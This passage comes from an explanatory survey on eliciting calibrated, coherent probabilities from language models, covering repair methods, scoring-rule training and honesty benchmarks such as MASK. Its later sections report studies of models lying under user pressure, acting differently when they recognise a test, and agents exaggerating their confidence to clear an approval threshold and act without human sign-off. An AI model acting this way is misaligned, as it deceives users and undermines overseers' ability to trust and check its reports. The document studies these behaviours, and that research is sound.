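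The guarantee also requires the projection that matches the score. Rescaling the same pair instead worsens the total Brier score from 1.625 to 1.784 if the bank cuts.

Repair has had mixed results in experiments. Dragonevskiy projected the untrained answers of a small model on 206 sets of related claims about real things. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

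One possible reason is a bias towards "yes". Suppose a model gives a true claim 0.8 and its negation 0.6. The second answer is on the wrong side of 0.5, but projection turns the pair into 0.6 and 0.4, which are both on the right side. With two paraphrases, the same bias would push both answers in the same direction, so combining them wouldn't cancel it. The model also did no better than chance on the paraphrases, so there was little knowledge to combine. The fall of 3.3 points amounts to 14 answers at most, so it could be due to chance.

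Paleka and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with ArbitrageForecaster, a program that automatically repairs answers. Given a question, it writes a related one, such as a negation or a paraphrase, and asks a model both. It then adjusts the two answers until a bookmaker can no longer profit from them under the log score, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. For a paraphrase, the adjusted answer is the log-odds average of the two.

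One round of repair doesn't make the forecaster consistent. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the original question, the program pairs it with the first paraphrase and returns about 0.55. When asked the first paraphrase, it pairs that with the second and returns about 0.65. Paleka and colleagues therefore repaired the forecaster repeatedly, for up to four rounds. They estimated that using all ten consistency checks would cost about $0.02 per question for one round and $2,500 for four, so they tried only a few of the checks. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results on questions from news articles. The first five rows are average violations, and lower is better in every row.

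| | No repair | Negation, four rounds | Paraphrase, four rounds | Law of total probability, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| "A and B" check | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional probability check | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
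| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Repairing negations almost eliminated conflicts between the probabilities of events and their complements, but it more than doubled violations of the conditional probability rule and made the forecasts less accurate. Repairing paraphrases and repairing violations of the law of total probability each made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues conclude that these repairs don't reliably make forecasts more accurate, or more consistent on checks the program wasn't targeting.

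A repair also mixes the model's errors on the related question into the estimate. If GPT-4o-mini handles negated questions badly, averaging would make its good answers worse. That might explain why negation helped in one experiment and hurt in the other, although neither tested this explanation. It makes sense to try a repair on questions with known outcomes before relying on it.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of repairs so far. A version of GPT-5.1 with web search answered 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including its negation, a set of alternatives and a series of broader or narrower events. The table shows how much each repair changed the Brier score and two kinds of conflict.

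| Repair | Brier score | Probabilities that should add up to 1 | Narrower event rated likelier than a broader one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained language model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |

Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than twice as much as projection did, even though projection removed every conflict and averaging left many in place. So a repair that makes forecasts more coherent may not improve their accuracy the most.

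The trained model in the last row was the most accurate. It reads all the related forecasts and the reasoning behind each one, then revises them. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as projection's. Projection does not use the reasons behind each number, as in Joshua's case.

Lindley and colleagues considered the simpler alternative of asking the person to resolve the conflict however they think best. The untrained language model in the table did something similar, and its revised forecasts were perfectly consistent but less accurate than the originals.

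### What to tell the user

For the answers of 0.62 and 0.48, a good report might read: "The probability is about 0.57. The model's average answers implied 0.62 or 0.52, depending on whether we asked about a cut or no cut. We used twelve wordings, half of them negated, and adjusted the two averages equally so that they summed to 1." This gives the user a number to act on and enough detail to repeat the procedure.

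The range matters because the single number depends on the choice of rule. It runs from the direct answer to the implied one, and all three rules give a result within it. Lindley and colleagues suggest a range like this as a starting point and leave open whether further reasonable requirements could narrow it to one number.

The range shows how far the answers disagree. It does not show that the model has a vague belief or that the true probability is likely to be inside the range. Averaging many wordings makes the statistical error look small, so reporting only that error would hide the remaining disagreement.

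When a report gives ranges for several events, they must also pass Walley's test, which means that at least one coherent set of probabilities has to fit inside all of them. Suppose the ranges for the bank's decision are:

- Small cut: 0.20 to 0.40
- Large cut: 0.10 to 0.15
- No cut: 0.60 to 0.65

Exactly one of these outcomes will happen, so the test only requires that the lowest values add up to at most 1 and the highest to at least 1. The sums are 0.90 and 1.20, so the ranges pass. For example, the probabilities 0.25, 0.13 and 0.62 fall within the ranges and add up to 1. If the range for no cut had been 0.35 to 0.40, the highest values would have added up to only 0.95, and the ranges would have failed.

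Ranges that pass may still be wider than necessary. The probability of no cut is at least 0.60 and the probability of a large cut is at least 0.10, so the probability of a small cut is at most 0.30. The report should therefore give 0.20 to 0.30 for a small cut instead of 0.20 to 0.40. The same method gives ranges for events that nobody asked about. For example, the probability of a cut of any size must be between 0.35 and 0.40. When the events overlap, a linear program can find these limits.

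Sometimes it is better not to give a single number. Dragonevskiy proposes that a system should decline to answer when its range is too wide or when a bookmaker could profit from its answers. With real models, the second condition needs some tolerance for noise, or the system would hardly ever answer.

Based on the results in *Latent Coherence*, if models declined to answer whenever the direct answer and the decomposition differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol would decline in 2 of 130 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 32. Larger gaps went with larger errors, so this rule would withhold many of the worst answers. But even when the gap was 0.1 or less, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41 in log-odds, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

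Under the same threshold, we would report 0.57 for the likelier cut in our two examples, because the two answers differ by 0.41 in log-odds. For the unlikely cut, 0.05 and 0.15 differ by 1.21, so we would tell the user that the model's answers imply anything from 5% to 15% and don't support a reliable single estimate.

Whether the range is good enough depends on the decision. A borrower who would fix their mortgage rate if the probability of a rate cut were below 20% can go ahead, because the whole range is below 20%. An insurer who has to set a price needs a better source than this model.

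## Training models to give honest and consistent probabilities

Averaging and projection adjust a model's answers after it gives them. Developers can also train the model itself, by rewarding accurate probabilities or penalizing conflicting ones. In experiments, both kinds of training have greatly improved the reported probabilities. It is less clear whether the new probabilities are more honest, because training a model differs from paying a forecaster.

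### Paying a forecaster and training one

Paying a weather forecaster according to the Brier score is meant to give her a reason to report the credence in rain she already has, perhaps 0.7, rather than to change it. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to have a credence already. A program samples several answers from the model, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the higher-scoring answers more likely.

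Suppose the training data include a past meeting at which the European Central Bank cut rates. The model sees only information from before the meeting, and in four attempts it estimates the probability of a cut as 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.49, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.235. The program makes 0.6 and 0.8 more likely because their scores are better than the average, and makes 0.3 and 0.5 less likely. On a single question, this always favours the answer that gives the actual outcome the highest probability. But the bank won't cut in every similar case, and over many cases the adjustments balance out when the reported probabilities match how often a cut follows.

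This calculation doesn't use the model's beliefs. In the earlier example, the model is 90% confident in a class of claims of which 60% are true. A forecaster with those credences would expect its best score from reporting 0.9. But training uses the actual scores, which average 0.33 for reports of 0.9 and a better 0.24 for reports of 0.6, so it pushes the reports towards 0.6. If the model's internal confidence also falls to 0.6, its reports are both calibrated and honest. If its confidence stays at 0.9, the model has learned to give calibrated reports that misstate its confidence.

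Training could also give a model an estimate it didn't have before. Logistic regression fits a simple formula to past outcomes by minimizing the log score, and its probabilities can be excellent even though the formula has no beliefs. A language model might learn to report an estimate it already had, or it might learn to form a new one because doing so improves its score.

### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

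Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason about a question, answer it, and state its confidence in the answer. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is:

R = c − (q − c)²

One might worry that the model could earn a good calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. To see why this doesn't pay, suppose an answer has probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then:

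p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is p, which gives an expected reward of p². This reward is larger for answers that are more likely to be correct, so the model also does best by giving its most probable answer rather than a deliberately wrong one, which earns nothing.

The log score doesn't work in this combined reward because it can favor deliberately wrong answers. An answer with an even chance of being right would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0. The model would therefore get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A proper scoring rule isn't enough on its own when the forecaster also chooses the claim it is forecasting. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward works with the Brier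 score and with other proper rules whose penalties are bounded.

The model was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, then tested on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Model | Correct answers | Ranking score | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
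| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and reduced the number of correct answers only very slightly. On the other datasets it halved the error, but left a large gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for a model rewarded only for correctness.

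The classifier in the third row is a second copy of the original model. Damani and colleagues trained it to read a question and the first model's written solution, and to predict whether the solution was right. It had no access to the first model's activations, yet its calibration error was only 0.07. So a separate model can achieve most of this improvement without access to the first model's credences. The model in the last row may still be using internal information about its own reliability, but its good calibration isn't strong evidence of that.

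The model also became more consistent, although the reward never compares two answers. Its confidence varied less between lines of reasoning that led to the same answer, and it less often gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Some such improvement is expected, since two reports that are each within 0.05 of the true frequency can't be more than 0.10 apart.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the confidence more directly. When a model is about to write a percentage, it has a probability for each number from 0 to 100. Instead of sampling one number and scoring it, they score all of them at once. If the model writes i% with probability wᵢ, its loss is:

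Σᵢ wᵢ (c − i/100)²

If the answer has probability p of being right, the average number the model would write is m and the variance of those numbers is v, the expected loss is:

(m − p)² + v + p(1 − p)

The model can reduce the first two terms. Suppose p is 0.7 and the model is equally likely to write 60% or 80%. Its average answer is right, but its expected loss is 0.01 higher than that of a model that always writes 70%. Li and colleagues prove that the best model always writes the available number closest to p. Training on this loss therefore discourages random variation between repeated answers to one prompt, but it doesn't compare answers to different prompts.

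They trained three models on HotpotQA only. The table gives calibration errors before and after training. The last two columns are averages over four datasets that they didn't use in training.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | After | Other datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

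The method worked much less well for Qwen, whose error on school mathematics problems barely changed. However, the trained models also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives when they had to describe their confidence as high, medium or low, so they had evidently learned more than which digits to write.

### Five proper rules with different results

In theory, the choice of proper scoring rule shouldn't matter, because all proper rules reward the same report. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, using GPT-OSS-120B, the model from the stock-return test. They trained five versions on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule, and tested them on 965 other questions. Each question came with summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, and the outcome came from later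 articles.

Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²), and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 0.5. In the table, lower is better except for the ranking score.

| Training rule | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Ranking score |
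|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rules helped. For comparison, 28.5% of the test events happened, so forecasting 0.285 for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.204. Beta(8,8), however, left most of the original calibration error in place, perhaps because it gives little weight to errors far from 0.5, where most of these forecasts belong.

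Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three sources. Bias is the tendency to forecast too high or too low overall, information is the part of the variation between forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't. Training with the Brier score improved information more, by 3.7% of the original Brier score compared with 1.3% for the log score. Training with the log score reduced noise more, by 2.6% compared with 0.4%.

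Each rule had only one training run, so some of these differences could be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues trained three more models with each of the two main rules, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651) than the Brier-trained ones (0.1662), so the small lead in the table isn't evidence that either rule is better. The difference in information and noise remained. Answer lengths also varied greatly between models trained with different rules, which may have contributed.

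If every version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to report a single credence that the original model already had, they should all have reported about the same numbers. The numbers differed, which suggests that training partly determines the estimate. Properness determines which report scores best, but the models don't reach that report in 200 rounds, and the scoring rules differ in how strongly they correct each error during training.

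### Why the best score can reward inconsistency

Even perfect training wouldn't necessarily make a model's answers agree across wordings. Dragonevskiy's two-author example illustrated this for a model that predicts text, and it can also happen when developers score forecasts against real events.

We can group the training questions by the information x that comes with them and by their wording w. If f(x, w) is the share of events in a group that happened, then reporting f(x, w) gives the best average score in that group, because the Brier score is proper. The best report therefore depends on the wording whenever, among questions with the same information, events happened more often under one wording than another.

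Suppose journalists tend to ask whether the bank will "finally" cut rates when they have heard that a cut is likely. Among questions with the same background articles, half use "finally", and the cut happens for 60% of those and 40% of the rest. Answering 0.6 and 0.4 gives an average Brier score of 0.24, which is better than the 0.25 from answering 0.5 to both, so training favours the inconsistent answers. This is good forecasting as long as journalists ask the questions. But a user who adds "finally" for no particular reason gets a probability that is 0.2 higher, and a bookmaker who chooses the wording can make a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per unit staked.

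A model can also learn to be inconsistent because its training data contain only one form of question. In Turtel and colleagues' training set, only 27% of the answers were yes, as expected if most questions ask whether something newsworthy will happen soon. For all five rules, the largest part of the improvement came from reducing bias, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original. Lower probabilities are the right correction for "Will the bank cut rates?" But if the model also lowered its probability for "Will the bank leave rates unchanged?", its two answers would add up to less than 1, and the training score would not reflect the inconsistency.

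Developers can remove both problems from the training data by asking each question in every wording, including the negation, with the same background information. Then f no longer depends on the wording. The reports that score best are also coherent across related events, because they are all frequencies in the same set of cases. But this method covers only the wordings the developers thought of, and a model that falls short of the best score can still be inconsistent.

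### Penalizing the bookmaker's profit

The alternative is to penalize the inconsistency directly. Dragonevskiy multiplies the arbitrage profit by a weight and adds it to an ordinary loss for answering factual questions correctly. If the model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability r, the profit is |p + r − 1|/2. If it gives the same claim probability p in one format and s in another, the profit is |p − s|/2.

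In his first experiment, he trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with different random seeds. The typical profit from claims and their negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003 on claims that weren't in the training data. But in two of the four runs, the model did no better than chance on simple chains of reasoning, such as working out who is oldest from two comparisons. Some of its probabilities had moved to 0.5. Others had become extreme, and were consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.

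The penalty doesn't prevent either failure, because both kinds of answers can be coherent. For answers of 0.62 and 0.48, it pushes both down equally, regardless of which is wrong. Dragonevskiy predicted that training might collapse in this way unless something tied the probabilities to the truth.

He therefore added a Brier term for claims whose truth he knew, leaving out claims about fictional objects, for which 0.5 is a reasonable answer. He also kept the best version from each run, judged on separate questions. To find out which part of the loss caused the improvement, he later trained models with the Brier term but no arbitrage penalty.

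| Loss | Profit from negations | Profit between formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55.3% | 73.0% |
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Facts and arbitrage penalty | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Facts and Brier term | 0.118 | 0.137 | not given | not given |
| Facts and both | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

(The third row is from the first experiment. Models trained on facts only in that experiment got 86.2% of the facts and 95.0% of the chains right.)

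Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but slightly less coherent. The Brier term more than halved the profit from negations, which makes sense because it teaches the model that the negation of a true claim is false. Only the arbitrage penalty reduced the conflicts between formats. With both terms, eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability, and one of the other two missed it by one percentage point. The Brier term may not be the only reason the model didn't collapse, because Dragonevskiy started choosing the best version of each run in the same experiment.

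The model seems to have learned more than a fixed set of sentence patterns. After the training was repeated on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, replacing the trained phrase "it is not the case that" with "it is false that" raised the profit from almost zero to only 0.005, compared with 0.126 for models without the penalty.

The penalty also doesn't require someone to list every profitable bet in advance. In another experiment, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to act as the bookmaker. It could spread its money over four real opportunities and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated claim, without being told which were which. It learned to put 75% of its money on the real ones. Penalizing the model for the network's profits reduced the model's incoherence about as much as the exact calculation had, although the model's accuracy on chains fell to 73.5%.

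Training was less reliable on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The profit from negations fell from 0.118 to zero and the profit between formats from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on facts, about what guessing would score. Halving the weight on the arbitrage penalty or raising the weight on the Brier term prevented collapse in four further runs, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

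A low arbitrage profit is also less informative for this model because, even before training, it was nearly certain about almost everything, including claims about fictional objects it had no information about. SmolLM3-3B, by contrast, was much more certain about real things than about fictional ones.

Other methods train a model to agree with itself, which is easier. Dragonevskiy contrasts his penalty with Pres and colleagues' *Self-CTRL*, which he says rewards agreement among a model's samples. A model that always gives a cut 0.7 and no cut 0.5 would pass that test every time, even though the two probabilities sum to more than 1. To reduce drift, Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a model toward its own later answers. This can teach the model to reach its final probability sooner, but it doesn't correct that probability if it is wrong.

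### A predictor designed to be honest

All of these methods start with a model that learned by imitating text. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes to build a different kind of system, called "Scientist AI". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, the Predictor, which only assigns probabilities to statements.

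They call the Predictor honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its answers should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a fixed prior on a fixed collection of data, and the effects of giving an answer should not influence what the answer is. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if its data or prior are poor. This definition compares the Predictor's answers with an ideal calculation instead of with its beliefs, so it makes sense even if the Predictor has no beliefs. It also gives each question one right answer, although nobody can compute that answer exactly.

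The training data must distinguish what is true from what somebody said. Measurements and proven theorems enter the data as facts, while most other text enters as a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. When the system learns from such a record, it must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why the source made it. This would address the problem in Dragonevskiy's two-author example. The Predictor would treat each assertion as evidence about its author, and possibly about the claim, and would answer a question about the claim itself instead of predicting which author is writing.

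The Predictor can answer directly or average over possible explanations. In the central bank example, a component called the Explainer might generate the explanation that the answer depends on whether there is a recession. Averaging over both cases would then give an answer that follows the law of total probability, which the direct answer might violate. Bengio and colleagues compare answering directly to fast intuition and averaging to slow reasoning, and they expect averaging to generalize better and be more coherent.

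The training objective must be zero only when every answer matches the posterior. Because the posterior is coherent, the objective always penalizes conflicting answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that this discourages plausible explanations that don't support their conclusions, because the probabilities in the explanation would conflict with the final answer. The incentive is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee that the averaged answer is the better one. In Potash's tests of existing models, the answer calculated from components was closer to the truth less than half the time.

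Their argument that the Predictor will be accurate depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, they assume that, with enough training, errors larger than any fixed size become rare on the questions people ask. Their result that serious overconfidence becomes rare follows directly, because an answer above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, for instance, is off by more than 0.05. Whether a real system would approach the posterior in this way is an empirical question.

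They also assume that the data are informative and that nobody has chosen them to manipulate the system. Statements in the factual format must keep their intended meaning even in subjects where the training data contain almost nothing but people's claims. The paper specifies what sorting facts from claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it doesn't report a trained Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that a network could hold knowledge that never appears in its explanations, so even this design could leave a gap between what a system represents and what it reports.

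Their requirement that developers never reward a Predictor for the consequences of releasing its answers also applies to ordinary scoring-rule training. Suppose a well-known model gives a bank run a probability of 0.9, depositors read this and panic, and the run happens. The forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01. The model would also have scored 0.01 if it had said 0.1 and depositors had stayed calm, so that no run happened. A model trained on such outcomes could learn to give answers that make events more predictable. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by training on past events, whose outcomes the model's answers couldn't affect.

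### When confidence decides what a model may do

A reported probability can also have consequences for the model. A company might let a coding agent change its software without human approval whenever the agent reports at least 80% confidence that the change is correct. If training rewards both accurate confidence and completed work, the agent can earn more reward by exaggerating its confidence.

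Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out when this pays. Suppose an agent's chance of success is p and the approval threshold is t. The training reward multiplies the Brier penalty by a weight C, and the agent gains an amount A if the company lets it act. Reporting t instead of p costs C(t − p)², so the agent does better by exaggerating whenever:

A > C(t − p)²

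With a threshold of 0.8, a true chance of 0.6 and C = 1, reporting 0.8 instead of 0.6 lowers the expected score by 0.04. If the gain from acting is larger than that, 0.8 is the best report, even though 0.6 would be best under the Brier score alone. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the reported confidence, even a small gain makes some exaggeration worthwhile.

They conclude that if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold, an agent can't always choose it, report its exact chance of success and act without permission. It can do any two of these. If the most useful action has a 60% chance of success, the agent can report 0.6 and wait for approval, report 0.8 and go ahead, or switch to an easier task at which it really has an 80% chance of success.

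The company could raise its threshold to allow for exaggeration. If A is 0.01 and C is 1, it can set a threshold of 0.9 and approve exactly the tasks with at least a 0.8 chance of success. An agent with a 0.8 chance is just willing to claim 0.9, while one with a 0.75 chance would lose more than it gained. But the agent now reports 0.9 for every chance of success between 0.8 and 0.9. If A is above 0.04, even a threshold of 1 would let through some unsuitable tasks.

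Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive without training a model. For each of 100 tasks, they sampled up to 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, measured each answer's confidence from its token probabilities, and selected the answer with the highest combined reward. With 32 answers, a large bonus for passing the threshold made the Brier score of the selected answers 41% worse than with no bonus. On tasks where the model's success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% without selection. This confirms which answers the reward favours but doesn't establish how quickly a model would learn to produce them, especially since the selection program could check which answers were correct.

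They suggest two ways to keep confidence reports accurate. The company can commit the agent to handing every task below the threshold to someone competent, which works only if the company can enforce that rule. Or it can get the confidence report from a separate critic. Developers train the critic only on the Brier score and don't reward it when the agent acts, so it has no incentive to exaggerate. But like Damani and colleagues' classifier, the critic gives its own estimate of whether the agent will succeed, which may differ from the agent's own.

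## Checking a stated estimate against what the model believes

A fund manager asks a model how likely the European Central Bank is to cut rates before July. She says her fund has bet on a cut and she would like a high number for her letter to investors. The model answers 0.85, but it averages 0.60 when nobody mentions a fund. It may be giving her the high number she wants, which would be dishonest, or its answers may vary this much even without the mention of a fund.

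### Comparing neutral and pressured answers

To tell these apart, we need to know how much the model's answers vary without pressure. We can ask about the cut in a dozen neutral wordings, each in a fresh session, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the answers. We count the manager's 0.85 as a real shift only if it is well outside that spread.

If the standard deviation is 0.03, the shift of 0.25 is more than eight standard deviations, so rewording noise can't plausibly explain it. If the standard deviation is 0.18, the same shift is only 1.4 standard deviations. When answers follow a bell curve, about one in six is at least that far from the mean, so rewording noise could easily produce 0.85. We then can't tell whether the answer was honest, because a model that was flattering the manager could have given the same number.

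Repeating the pressured question in different wordings helps. If ten pressured wordings also average 0.85 and vary as much as the neutral ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.08, and the shift is more than three times that. This would show that the pressure raises the model's answers, but not how much it raised any particular answer.

A large spread may also come from persistent incoherence. Suppose the six positive wordings all give 0.78 and the six negated ones all imply 0.42. The mean is still 0.60 and the standard deviation is still 0.18, but the manager asked a positive question, so we should compare the answer she got with 0.78, which makes the shift only 0.07. The best test therefore keeps the wording of the question fixed and adds or removes only the remark about the fund.

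Pressure can also change what the model believes. Professional investors presumably have some reason for betting on a cut, so a sensible forecaster might raise its estimate a little after hearing about the fund. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) similarly warn in *Did you lie?* that a model playing a character may sincerely adopt the character's false belief, in which case its statement isn't a lie.

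To check, we can mention the fund's bet but ask for the most accurate number, which gives the model the same information without the incentive. If the model then answers 0.65, the information explains 0.05 of the shift and the pressure explains the other 0.20. We can also remove the pressure and ask again in the same conversation. If the model returns to 0.60, the 0.85 probably wasn't its belief. If it still answers 0.85, either its belief has changed or it is repeating an exaggeration.

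### How MASK identifies a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what 30 models state with what they believe, using 1,500 examples. Most examples combine a factual claim, neutral questions about it, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, such as a request for a misleading press statement. The benchmark excludes prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, because these could change the model's belief.

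In one test, researchers find out what a model believes by asking it the same neutral question three times. For a yes-or-no claim, they also ask two related questions. If all the answers agree, they treat the shared answer as the model's belief and count a contradictory answer under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count a lie, whatever the model says under pressure. Another language model works out which claim each answer makes. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the language model's labels and the hand labels led to the same final result 86.4% of the time.

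The table shows five of the models. "Neither" covers evasive answers and cases with no consistent belief. The last column gives the share of examples on which the model lied at least once in ten runs of the same pressure prompt.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies | Lied at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 42.1% |
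| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 63.0% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 35.8% |

The MASK benchmark's main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies, so a model can score well by having no consistent beliefs. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 86.9%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%, although Claude was honest more than three times as often. Scale Labs' public ranking page, *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished examples, warns that unclear beliefs raise the score.

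This also affects the benchmark's best-known result, that models trained with more compute are more accurate but not more honest. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples on which a model had no consistent belief, the negative correlation with honesty weakened, and on the version with ten runs it disappeared. The evidence that scale doesn't make models more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them less honest.

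Whether a model lied depended much more on the prompt than on chance. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had lied at random in 26.6% of runs, it would have lied at least once in ten runs on about 95% of the examples. It actually did so on 42.1%. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure to lie, whether its earlier answer was true. Its replies matched their classification in 83.6% of the cases they had marked as honest or lying.

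MASK has two gaps for someone who wants a probability. It compares definite claims, so if a model's estimated probability of a rate cut rose from 0.60 to 0.85 under pressure, both estimates would favour a cut and MASK wouldn't count the exaggeration as a lie. It also asks an identical question three times, which detects random variation but little of the noise from rewording. The two related questions would catch some conflicts between wordings, but not most.

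### Newer results and what counts as lying

Some later models score much higher on MASK. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 95.3% on Scale Labs' ranking, compared with 60.1% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports 88.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and about 45% for the coding model it describes. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that most of the seven newer models tested still fit the earlier relationship between training compute and honesty, but two were much more honest than their compute would predict.

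Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

High scores may also partly reflect models recognizing the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) chose MASK's prompts over those of two other benchmarks to get models to remark that they were being tested. A model that suspects a test might be more honest than it would be with a real fund manager.

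The results also depend on how researchers treat role-play. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a corrected version of MASK that doesn't count an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. On this version, Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. We can't compare these figures with Grok 2's 63.0%, because both the models and the grading changed. The correction is reasonable in principle, since an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying. But a press officer who says something false to reporters is lying, even though she is also playing a role, so the measured rate depends heavily on what counts as "obviously" playing a role.

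Researchers at Anthropic built on MASK's scenarios for a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples, most of which test other things. They avoided the question of intent. If a model says one thing when asked neutrally, says the opposite under pressure and sticks to it when challenged, they think something has gone wrong, whether we call it lying or inconsistency. That is good enough for finding models that need fixing, but less useful to the fund manager. If the model lied, she should use its neutral estimate, but if it is merely inconsistent, she may not be able to rely on that estimate either.

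Other recent tests try to make sure that a false answer isn't just a mistake. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Liars' Bench counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about something it otherwise answers correctly. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) applies a similar idea to customer-service agents, in cases where the customer is entitled to something the company would rather not give.

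### Testing lie detectors on verified beliefs

Researchers often test lie detectors on models trained to deceive, but such a model may not believe the truth it is supposed to be hiding. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might say it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined seven families of these models and found little evidence that most of them believed the truth they were supposed to be hiding.

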